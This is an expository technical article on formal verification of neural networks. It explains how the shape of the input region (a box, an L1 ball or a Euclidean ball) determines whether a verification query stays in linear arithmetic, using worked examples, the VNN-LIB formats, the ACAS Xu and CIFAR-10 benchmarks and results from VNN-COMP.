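# How the shape of the input region determines the arithmetic of a neural network verification query

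## What a verification query contains and which arithmetic it uses

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science concerned with proving properties of software mathematically. A verifier tries either to prove that a network meets some requirement on every input in a stated set or to find an input in the set on which it fails. The set is usually infinite, whereas a test covers only a finite sample of inputs. Interest in verification grew after researchers discovered adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that cause unexpected and unwanted changes in a network's output.

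A verification query is the question of whether any input in a given region makes the network's output violate a given requirement. It consists of the input region (also called the precondition), the network, and the negated requirement.

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) give a small example from adaptive cruise control in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. Their network takes the car's own speed x0, the relative speed x1 of another car and the distance x2 between the two, and returns a suggested acceleration y0. The input region is 0 ≤ x0 ≤ 50, −50 ≤ x1 ≤ 50 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 150. The requirement is −3 ≤ y0 ≤ 1. Its negation is y0 < −3 or y0 > 1, so the query is whether any input in this region makes the network return an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

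### Why "no solution" means "verified"

The requirement must hold for every input in the region, so it is false exactly when at least one input breaks it. A solver therefore looks for an input in the region that satisfies the negated requirement. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, and the solver reports "sat", for satisfiable. If it proves that none exists, it reports "unsat", and the requirement holds on the whole region. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns one of these two answers, whereas an incomplete method may also return "unknown".

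Negation often turns a requirement into a list of alternatives. Suppose a classifier with ten classes should keep assigning an image to class 0. The requirement is that output 0 is greater than each of the other nine outputs. Its negation is that output 1 is at least as large as output 0, or output 2 is, and so on through output 9. Each case compares only two outputs, so the arithmetic stays simple even though the formula gets longer.

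A counterexample is far easier to check than a proof. Anyone can run the network on the reported input and look at the output, whereas "unsat" is a claim about every point in the region. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, a correct answer of either kind earns ten points, a wrong one loses 150 and a timeout earns nothing (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. Because counterexamples are easy to check, when tools disagree the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid one.

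### When a query stays within linear arithmetic

A formula in linear arithmetic can multiply variables by constants, add them and compare the results, as in 3x1 − 2x2 ≤ 7. A constraint with a square such as x1², or a product of variables such as x1·x2, is quadratic and falls outside linear arithmetic. The distinction matters because most exact verifiers use methods for linear constraints.

Fully connected and convolutional layers cause no difficulty because they multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add fixed constants. The difficulty comes from the activation functions between these layers, most commonly the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is a straight line on either side of a kink at zero.

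A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2)

An activation pattern specifies which ReLU units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero). This network has four patterns, and under each, f is a linear formula.

| x1 + 2x2 | 2x1 + x2 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 3x1 + 3x2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + 2x2 |
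| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x1 + x2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 |

Suppose the requirement is that f stays below 5. The query is then whether f(x) ≥ 5 for some x in the region. For each row of the table, it consists of the two sign conditions, the inequality f(x) ≥ 5 with that row's formula in place of f, and the constraints that define the region. The sign conditions and the inequality are linear in every row. If the region's constraints are also linear, each row is a linear program (a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective), which standard algorithms solve exactly. The query is then four linear programs, and f can reach 5 if any one of them has a solution. If the region's constraints include a squared term, that term appears in all four rows.

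The same argument works for a ReLU network of any size, because such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into pieces with flat sides and is affine (linear plus a constant) on each. If the requirement is also linear, a quadratic constraint can come only from the input region.

The shape of the input region determines the arithmetic of a query only when the network is piecewise linear and the requirement on its outputs is linear. Sigmoid and tanh units, which VNN-LIB supports, are not piecewise linear, and the attention layers of a transformer multiply computed quantities by one another. A query about a network with either feature needs nonlinear arithmetic whatever the shape of the region. A query also needs nonlinear arithmetic if its requirement limits the Euclidean distance between two output vectors.

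### Three regions around the same point

A norm ball is the set of inputs within some distance r of a centre x0, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The p-norm of a vector d is (|d1|^p + … + |dn|^p)^(1/p), and the infinity-norm is the largest of the |di|. For the small network, the balls with centre 0 and radius 1 for three choices of p are familiar figures in the plane.

With p = infinity, the ball is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its constraints are −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. A region like this, where the limits on each input do not depend on the other, is called a box.

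With p = 1, the ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its constraint |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1 is equivalent to four inequalities: x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 − x2 ≤ 1, −x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and −x1 − x2 ≤ 1. These are still linear, but each one involves both inputs.

When p = 2, the ball is the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. This constraint is quadratic, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes the disc exactly.

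The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and all three boundaries meet at the diamond's four corners. They differ most along the diagonals. A line from the centre towards (1, 1) leaves the diamond at (0.5, 0.5), the disc at about (0.71, 0.71) and the square at its corner. The diamond has area 2, the disc about 3.14 and the square 4. The network and the question "can f reach 5?" are the same for each figure, so any difference in the answer, or in the work needed to find it, comes from the region.

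### How solvers avoid checking every pattern

Checking the patterns one at a time works for two ReLU units. The cruise control network has 30, in hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, so it has up to 2^30 patterns, about a billion. Many of those match no input, but a solver still needs a way to rule them out many at a time.

One way is to relax the problem, that is, to replace the exact network with a larger and simpler set of possibilities. Suppose a solver knows that the input z of some ReLU unit lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with l negative and u positive. The true output y follows a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle relaxation allows every point of the triangle with those three corners:

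y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

All three conditions are linear and no case distinction remains, but they are looser than the ReLU itself. With l = −2 and u = 4, for example, the triangle lets y go up to 4/3 at z = 0, where the real ReLU returns 0. If the largest output under the relaxation meets the requirement, the real network meets it too. If it violates the requirement, the result is inconclusive, because that maximum may occur at a point that no actual input produces. A unit whose limits have the same sign is always on or always off and needs no triangle. Since the limits l and u come from the input region, a smaller region means thinner triangles and fewer of them.

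Bound propagation is a cheaper relative of this. For each unit it keeps just one linear function below the output and one above, then substitutes these backwards through the layers. The result is a single linear upper bound on the network's output, f(x) ≤ c·x + b, valid for every x in the region (and a lower bound of the same kind). What remains is to find the largest value of c·x over the region. For a ball of radius r in the p-norm around x0, a closed formula gives it:

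maximum of c·x = c·x0 + r‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm here is the dual of the p-norm. The formula follows from how r limits movement away from the centre. Under p = infinity, every input can move by the full r, so each moves in the direction that raises c·x, and the gain is r times the sum of the |ci|. Under p = 1, the absolute changes to the inputs can sum to at most r, and the gain is largest when the input with the largest |ci| takes the whole change. Under p = 2, the best move is in the direction of c, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The linear function 3x1 + 4x2 on the three unit balls shows how much the results can differ.

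| Ball | p | q | Maximum of 3x1 + 4x2 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | infinity | 4 | (0, 1) |
| Disc | 2 | 2 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Square | infinity | 1 | 7 | (1, 1) |

The formula is also exact for the disc, although the disc's constraint is quadratic. A method that only propagates bounds can therefore handle a round region by changing one norm in its last step. (The same formula gives the limits l and u for first-layer units, whose inputs are linear in x.) Curvature becomes a problem when the bounds are too loose to settle the query and the solver has to use exact reasoning.

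Branch and bound is the usual next step. The solver splits an undecided query into parts, either by cutting the region into pieces or by treating one ReLU unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. It computes new bounds for each part, drops the parts that are settled and splits the rest again. In the worst case, splitting on ReLU units produces complete activation patterns, which are the rows of the table above. The solver's ability to handle the region's own constraints then limits the final exact check.

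An alternative is to hand the whole query to a general optimization program as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU unit gets a switch δ that is 0 for off and 1 for on, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, and δ = 1 forces y = z. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints give exactly the triangle relaxation. If δ stays binary and the input region is a disc, the program becomes a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which requires a different class of solver.

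Real tools mix these techniques. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers say it also uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

### How queries are written down

A solver reads the three parts of the query from files. The network is normally stored in ONNX, a widely used exchange format for trained models. The region and the negated requirement go into a separate text file in VNN-LIB, the format that VNN-COMP has used since its second edition. Users need not write VNN-LIB by hand. Daggitt et al. (2024) treat it as a low-level format that a compiler generates from specifications written in a richer language.

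VNN-LIB 1.0 took its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for solvers that decide logical formulas with arithmetic in them. It had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers ended up with incompatible variants. The 1.0 paper by Demarchi and colleagues itself permits two ways of naming an element of a multi-dimensional input, one with an index per dimension and one with a single running number.

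More seriously, version 1.0 did not formally define what a file means. Demarchi and colleagues read the condition on the outputs as describing the safe zone, while VNN-COMP reads the file as describing a counterexample. For example, a user might write the cruise control condition −3 ≤ y0 ≤ 1 as a requirement. Under the competition's convention, a solver would report "sat" as soon as it found a single safe acceleration, and the user would mistake a well-behaved network for a faulty one.

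It is unclear which arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints and that version 2.0 supports non-linear operations. But Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Most likely, version 1.0 formally inherited multiplication from SMT-LIB, but its parsers supported much less arithmetic.

Version 2.0 came out in December 2025, and the formal paper followed in May 2026. The new version has a precise grammar, in which an arithmetic expression can be a constant, a variable, or a sum, difference or product of other expressions. It also fixes the meaning of a query: the query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. After a line with the version number, the running query over the square looks like this:

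```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (<= -1.0 X[0]))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= -1.0 X[1]))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 5.0))
```

The first four assertions are the region and the last is the negated requirement. (The type "real" permits the solver to calculate with real numbers, although the deployed network uses floating-point ones.) To ask the same question about the disc, one replaces the four region lines with a single line:

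```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))
```

This query is legal, but many solvers will be unable to decide it. The standard's designers planned for this. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists a set of named logics in the style of SMT-LIB, each describing a subset of the language that a verifier may support. In SMT-LIB, the name of a logic shows its arithmetic, with LRA standing for linear real arithmetic and NRA for non-linear real arithmetic. Version 2.0 also has a standard command with which a verifier reports its capabilities, and Roy and colleagues state that developers can adopt the new format without adding support for non-linear arithmetic.

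The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports by installing each registered solver and running the command. Users can filter solvers by the arithmetic they support. The database's example search uses the value POLY, which presumably stands for polynomial constraints and would include the disc.

In the summer of 2026, every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP had a version 2.0 file. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of these files but fell back on the 1.0 file when they met a construct they did not support. The *VNN-LIB Python* package, a parser for the new format, can rewrite arithmetic expressions in linear form and convert a query to the layout of earlier competitions. The rewriting helps with an expression like 2(x1 + x2) − x1, which is linear when multiplied out, but not with the disc's x1² + x2², which has no linear equivalent.

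## Boxes, the standard region for aircraft advisories and pixel noise

A box in n dimensions takes 2n single-variable inequalities, a lower and an upper limit for each input. Describing the same box by its corners would take 2^n points. The two best-known kinds of box query concern ranges of sensor readings and images with a little noise on every pixel.

### An aircraft query with five ranges

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented ten properties for these networks, and researchers still use them to benchmark verifiers.

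Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Property φ5 requires "strong right" when another aircraft, the intruder, is near and approaching from the left. Its region is a box:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
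|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 250 | 400 |
| Angle to the intruder (radians) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading (radians) | −3.141592 | −3.136592 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 | 400 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 | 400 |

Angles run counter-clockwise, so the intruder is 11 to 23 degrees to the left and flying in almost the opposite direction. The region has ten inequalities and 32 corners. The negated requirement has four alternatives, one for each other advisory that might score as low as "strong right".

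The sides of a box can have very different lengths. Here the relative heading varies by only 0.3 degrees, while the intruder may be hovering or flying at 400 feet per second. A box can also be flat: property φ4 fixes the relative heading at exactly 0. (One of the ten properties, φ6, has a region made of two boxes.)

In 2017, Katz and colleagues' solver took 19,355 seconds, more than five hours, to verify φ5. It timed out on φ7, whose box covers every angle and all distances up to 60,760 feet. VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 116 seconds per query. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries, because φ1 to φ4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six properties apply to one network each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, verifying 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

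### An image query with 3,072 ranges

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A local robustness query asks whether a network can change its answer anywhere in a small ball around a given test image x0. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use an infinity-norm ball. With radius 2/255 the region is

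x0_i − 2/255 ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + 2/255 for every input i

Stored images usually have 256 brightness levels, so a radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to move up or down by two levels, and a radius of 8/255 allows eight. In both cases, 6,144 inequalities define the region, two for each of the 3,072 colour values, and it has 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits.

Some of these points are not images, because a colour value cannot be below 0 or above 1. Intersecting the ball with the valid range [0,1]^n removes them:

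max(0, x0_i − 2/255) ≤ x_i ≤ min(1, x0_i + 2/255)

A colour value of 1/255, for example, can vary from 0 to 3/255. The region is still a box, but it is no longer a ball because some sides are now shorter than others. It also remains a box if the network expects each colour channel in shifted and rescaled units, because this only changes the numbers in the limits.

Kaulen and colleagues test the requirement by subtracting each other class's score from the correct class's score and looking for the smallest difference anywhere in the box. If that difference is positive, the network is robust on the whole region. Finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

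### Why solvers store a box as variable bounds

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, works on a table of equations and stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable outside the table. A constraint with several variables, such as 3x1 − 2x2 ≤ 7, needs a new variable b, a new row b = 3x1 − 2x2 and the limit b ≤ 7. A constraint on one variable, such as x1 ≤ 1, needs no new row, because the solver can store 1 as the upper limit of x1.

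Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output, where the input lies in [0, 1] and the output in [0.5, 1]. The three rows of their table all come from the network's weights, and none from these bounds. Commercial optimizers also keep bounds out of the constraints. Gurobi, which several verifiers use, handles bounds specially and adds no constraint for them, according to a reply to the question *Do Variable Bounds create constraints in the solver?* on its support forum.

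This saves work because simplex repeatedly rewrites its rows as it searches, and the CIFAR-10 box would otherwise add thousands of them. It also makes a box easy to change, since a solver can examine half of it by overwriting one stored number, without changing the table.

Stored limits also yield limits for other variables. If a row reads z = x1 − 2x2, then z can be at most the upper limit of x1 minus twice the lower limit of x2. The 2017 solver applies this rule throughout its search. Katz and colleagues found that after the solver had split on about a tenth of the ReLU units, the new limits often determined the state of all the others.

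### Interval arithmetic on the small network

The rule for z is an example of interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers. Over a box, it gives the exact range of every unit in the first layer because each input varies independently. For example, x1 + 2x2 is largest when both inputs are at their upper limits. The ranges remain exact after the ReLU because its output never decreases as its input grows.

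For the running network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2) on the square, both sums range over [−3, 3], so each ReLU unit returns a value between 0 and 3, and f is at most 6. Both units return 3 at the corner (1, 1), so 6 is the true maximum. Because f can reach 5, the box is not verified.

The violating inputs form a triangle in that corner, where x1 + x2 ≥ 5/3. It covers 1/72 of the square, so a test at a random point has a 71 in 72 chance of missing it.

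Interval arithmetic is no longer guaranteed to be exact after the first layer, because the hidden units depend on the same inputs. If the network subtracted its second unit from its first, interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3. But the first unit returns 3 only at (1, 1), where the second also returns 3. The true maximum of the difference is 1.5, at (−0.5, 1).

Certified training, which optimises a network for verifiable robustness as well as accuracy, uses these loose bounds. Each training step computes interval bounds for the outputs and penalises the network when those bounds fail to prove robustness. Kaulen and colleagues note that methods built on interval bounds currently give the best results in this field, perhaps surprisingly given how loose the bounds are.

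A linear function over a box always has a maximum at a corner, so counterexamples often lie on the boundary, as (1, 1) does. Rounding can then push a reported counterexample slightly outside the region. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted such points within a fixed tolerance, which effectively enlarged the box, so one tool could correctly verify the original box while another found a violation in the enlarged one. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the region's constraints exactly but still allow a small tolerance for the outputs.

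### Cutting a box along one input

A cut across one input splits a box into two smaller boxes, which the solver can treat just like the original. Two cuts are enough to locate the violation in the running example.

Cutting the square at x1 = 0 leaves a left half in which x1 + 2x2 is at most 2 and 2x1 + x2 is at most 1. There f is at most 3, so the left half is verified. The bound for the right half is still 6. Cutting that half at x2 = 0 gives a lower quarter in which f is again at most 3, and an upper quarter in which neither sum is negative. Both ReLU units are always on in the upper quarter, so f is 3x1 + 3x2 and its maximum is exactly 6.

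MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* applies this method to the aircraft networks. The program computes bounds for up to 8,192 boxes at a time. If it cannot verify a box, it searches it for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the box in two. It verifies φ5 this way, as well as φ1 on all 45 networks. For φ2, it reaches its limit on the number of rounds on two networks and leaves them undecided.

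Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give some idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. Agate, an early-stage tool that combines plain interval arithmetic with cuts along the inputs, verified 85 of the 139 properties that hold, against 54 for SuperSimple, which uses tighter bounds. (A bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid, so only its positive answers are informative.)

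Splitting the input box works well for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. Halving every side once produces 32 boxes. Doing the same to a CIFAR-10 box would produce 2^3072, and halving just a few of the sides barely shrinks the region. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on ReLU units. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLU units on larger ones, according to its entry for the competition.

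Some tools combine the two approaches. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of α,β-CROWN describe a technique that discards the parts of a subproblem's region where it has ruled out violations. It works with either kind of splitting, and it cut the total running time on one family of control problems by more than half.

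### How common boxes are in VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track and six in its extended track, with 3,618 queries in all. At least twelve of the regular benchmarks explicitly describe their regions as ranges, hypercubes or infinity-norm balls. They include small vision transformers with pixel noise of 1/255, controllers whose input region is the whole state space, and traffic sign classifiers. Others put boxes around sentence embeddings or camera images.

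The file formats suggest that the true share is much higher. All but four of the 30 benchmarks come with a VNN-LIB 1.0 file, and the organisers say that version could not express linear arithmetic constraints. The input regions in these 26 benchmarks, which contain 3,418 of the 3,618 queries (94%), are therefore almost certainly boxes or lists of boxes. One of the 26, LSNC-ReLU, concerns curved rings, but the curved part of the condition presumably applies to the network's outputs. The four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0 are all in the extended track.

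Tools are also designed around boxes. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, first extracts a lower and an upper limit for each input from the specification, then looks for violations between those limits.

### Where box queries still time out

A query over a simple region can still be slow, because the network itself can be hard to analyse. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed for the 2026 competition, came from a run on six image classifiers. All six had undergone certified training, which should make them easier to verify than ordinary networks. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved robustness.

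| Network | Images | Radius | Share of queries timed out | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 14.33% | 60.28% | 85.37% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.58% | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 4.01% | 28.35% | 41.89% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.36% | 27.81% | 41.21% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.34% | 35.49% | 57.19% |
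| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.32% | 34.60% | 57.74% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computation.

So many queries time out that it is unclear which network is more robust. At radius 2/255, the standard CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, 66.04% against 60.28% for the wide one. But if every undecided query turned out to be robust, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.61% against 72.62%.

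The larger CIFAR-10 boxes produced fewer timeouts, although for a fixed network a larger box is usually harder to verify. Around one ACAS Xu input, for example, Katz and colleagues verified an infinity-norm ball of radius 0.01 in 6 seconds, but a ball of radius 0.1 took 14,560 seconds. The CIFAR-10 results come from a different network for each radius, trained for that radius. Training for 8/255 probably does more to make a network's behaviour easy to capture with simple bounds, but it also greatly reduces accuracy.

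For the competition, Kaulen chose ten queries of varying difficulty for each network. Eighteen of the 60 queries had timed out in the original run. The tools had an average of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries (38), followed by Vibecheck (33). SuperSimple, which had solved half of the ACAS Xu queries without splitting, found 11 counterexamples in this competition but verified none of the queries.

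## L1 balls, linear but with coupled inputs

An L1 ball of radius r around x0 limits the total change across all the inputs rather than the change to each one separately. It contains every x with |x1 − x0_1| + … + |xn − x0_n| ≤ r, so the more one input changes, the less the others can change.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an L1 budget of 12 for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. An attacker could use all of it by raising 12 colour values from 0 to 1, or by changing all 3,072 values by 0.0039 each, just under one brightness level. A box with half-width 1/255 allows all 3,072 small changes but none of the 12 large ones.

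### Few corners, many faces

An L1 ball of radius r around x0 has 2n corners, because at each corner a single input changes by r, either up or down, and the others stay fixed. If d is the change x − x0, the condition |d1| + … + |dn| ≤ r holds exactly when ±d1 ± d2 … ± dn ≤ r holds for every choice of signs, because the largest of these sums is |d1| + … + |dn|. Each choice of signs gives one face, so there are 2^n faces. A box has 2^n corners and 2n faces.

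| Inputs | L1 ball: corners | L1 ball: faces | Box: corners | Box: faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 2^3072 | 2^3072 | 6,144 |

The diamond's four inequalities are easy to list. For an image such a list is impossible, but a few extra variables make it unnecessary.

### An encoding with 2n + 1 inequalities

For each input, add a variable u_i that is at least as large as the change to that input, and limit the sum of these variables:

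u_i ≥ x_i − x0_i for every i

u_i ≥ x0_i − x_i for every i

u_1 + … + u_n ≤ r

This takes n new variables and 2n + 1 linear inequalities. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,072 variables and 6,145 inequalities.

The encoding describes exactly the same inputs as the ball. If x is in the ball, setting each u_i to |x_i − x0_i| satisfies all the inequalities. Conversely, suppose some u satisfies the inequalities for a given x. The first two lines make each u_i at least |x_i − x0_i|, so the absolute changes sum to at most u_1 + … + u_n, which is at most r. Therefore x is in the ball.

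A u_i may be larger than the actual change, but this only leaves less of the allowed total for the other inputs. The encoding would not work for a region in which the total change must be at least r, because a solver could make the u_i large while leaving x at the centre.

An L1 ball takes a simplex solver more work than a box, because each of these 2n + 1 inequalities has several variables and so needs a row. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that avoids most of the rows. It writes each input as x_i = x0_i + p_i − m_i, where p_i is an increase between 0 and 1 − x0_i and m_i is a decrease between 0 and x0_i. Its program minimises the sum of all the p_i and m_i, but the same variables work with a fixed budget r. If we substitute this expression for x_i in the first layer, the region needs only one row, which limits the sum to r. The limits on p_i and m_i also keep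 every pixel between 0 and 1.

### The small network on the diamond

The running network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2) returns 3 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the diamond and 0 at the other two. Because f is a sum of ReLU units with positive weights, it is convex, and a convex function on a polytope is largest at a corner. The true maximum is therefore 3, and the requirement f < 5, which fails on the square, holds on the diamond. (Most networks also subtract some units from others. Their maximum can lie away from the corners, so checking the 2n corners proves nothing.)

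A solver that uses the triangle relaxation needs limits for the two hidden units first. By the dual-norm formula, x1 + 2x2 and 2x1 + x2 both range over [−2, 2] on the diamond. The upper edge of each triangle is then y ≤ z/2 + 1, and adding the two gives

f(x) ≤ 1.5(x1 + x2) + 2

On the diamond, x1 + x2 is at most 1, so the bound is 3.5.

Now suppose the solver takes its limits from the enclosing box, the square. Both ranges grow to [−3, 3], the upper edge becomes y ≤ z/2 + 1.5, and the bound on f becomes 1.5(x1 + x2) + 3. Its maximum over the diamond is 4.5. If the solver also maximizes over the square, x1 + x2 can reach 2 and the bound rises to 6.

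| Limits for the hidden units | Region in the last step | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (exact maximum) | Diamond | 3 |
| [−2, 2], from the dual norm | Diamond | 3.5 |
| [−3, 3], from the enclosing box | Diamond | 4.5 |
| [−3, 3], from the enclosing box | Square | 6 |

The first three bounds verify the query. If the requirement were f < 4, the bound of 3.5 would still be enough, but a solver with a bound of 4.5 would have to start splitting.

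### How much the enclosing box adds

The smallest box around an L1 ball of radius r has half-width r, since any one input can change by r if the others stay fixed. At a corner of this box, all n inputs have changed by r, so the L1 distance from the center is nr, which is n times the ball's radius. For a Euclidean ball and its box, the corresponding factor in the Euclidean norm is √n.

Replacing the ball with the box raises the largest gain in c·x from r times the largest |c_i| to r times the sum of the |c_i|, so how much the bound loosens depends on the weights. The gain is n times larger if all the weights have the same size, and unchanged if only one is non-zero. The hidden units of the small network have weights 1 and 2, so their limits grow by a factor of 1.5.

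For images, the enclosing box is useless once the radius reaches 1, because each pixel can then take any value between 0 and 1. The box therefore contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all of them the same label.

Bound propagation avoids this loss by substituting back to the inputs and applying the dual norm there. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method of this kind that also works with branch and bound. They developed it for Euclidean balls but state that it extends to every p-norm with p ≥ 1, including L1.

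Solvers based on mixed-integer programs can instead compute each unit's limits with two linear programs, one that minimizes the unit's input and one that maximizes it. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that these programs account for dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores. If the programs include the u_i, those dependencies include the shared budget.

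### Cutting an L1 ball along one input

A cut at x1 = 0 splits the diamond into two triangles, unlike a box, which splits into two boxes. The arithmetic stays linear, and a mixed-integer solver only has to change one stored limit. The dual-norm formula does not apply to a triangle, so a bound propagation tool has to keep both the budget and the current limits on each input, and maximize over the points that satisfy both.

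The coupling also has an advantage, because one cut can narrow both inputs. Cutting the diamond at x1 = 0.5 restricts x2 to [−0.5, 0.5] in the part where x1 ≥ 0.5, since |x1| + |x2| can be at most 1. The same cut in the square leaves the range of x2 unchanged in both parts.

### L1 balls cut by the pixel range

When the inputs are pixels, an intersection of this kind arises even before any splitting, because the inputs must lie in the valid range [0,1]^n. A box intersected with this range is still a box, but an L1 ball changes shape. With the budget of 12, all 6,144 corners of the ball are outside the range, because reaching one would require changing a single colour value by 12. Croce and Hein note that the difference is most prominent for L1 because its usual radius is much larger than the 0.5 common for L2 or the 8/255 common for the infinity-norm.

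They show that the maximum of a linear function c·x is still easy to compute over the cut ball. The method takes the inputs in decreasing order of |c_i| and moves each one in the direction that raises c·x, until that input reaches 0 or 1 or the budget runs out. For example, take x0 = (0.8, 0.5), r = 0.5 and the function 3x1 + 2x2. x1 can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1, which gains 0.6. The remaining 0.3 of the budget goes to x2 and gains another 0.6, for a total of 1.2. On the full ball, x1 would take the whole budget and the gain would be 1.5.

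For an image with random pixel values, each input has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should be used up after about 24 inputs. Croce and Hein calculated that the expected number is slightly higher. They also found that earlier attacks, which handled the pixel range only approximately, could not reach parts of the region, so earlier work had overestimated how robust some classifiers were.

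The parts of the L1 ball that the pixel range removes can greatly affect the bounds even when they have almost no volume. For example, an L1 ball of radius 2 around the centre of the box [−1, 1]^20 has only about 0.002% of its volume outside the box, according to the formulas in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), which studies changes to a fixed number of pixels. But a linear function whose two largest weights are 3 and 1 can rise above its value at the centre by up to 6 on the ball and only 4 on the intersection of the ball and the box.

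A verifier that ignores the pixel range is still sound, because it checks the whole L1 ball, which includes every allowed input. But its bounds are looser, and it may report a counterexample that is not a valid image. In a mixed-integer program, the pixel range only adds limits on individual variables, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Exact verification of L1 balls

VNN-COMP offers little evidence on L1 balls because nearly all its regions are boxes. Most of the evidence comes from work on mixed-integer programs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses such programs to find the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an input. Its main result concerns infinity-norm balls, but according to the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), its tool MIPVerify can also minimise other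 p-norms. The survey's own implementation of the method accepts only boxes.

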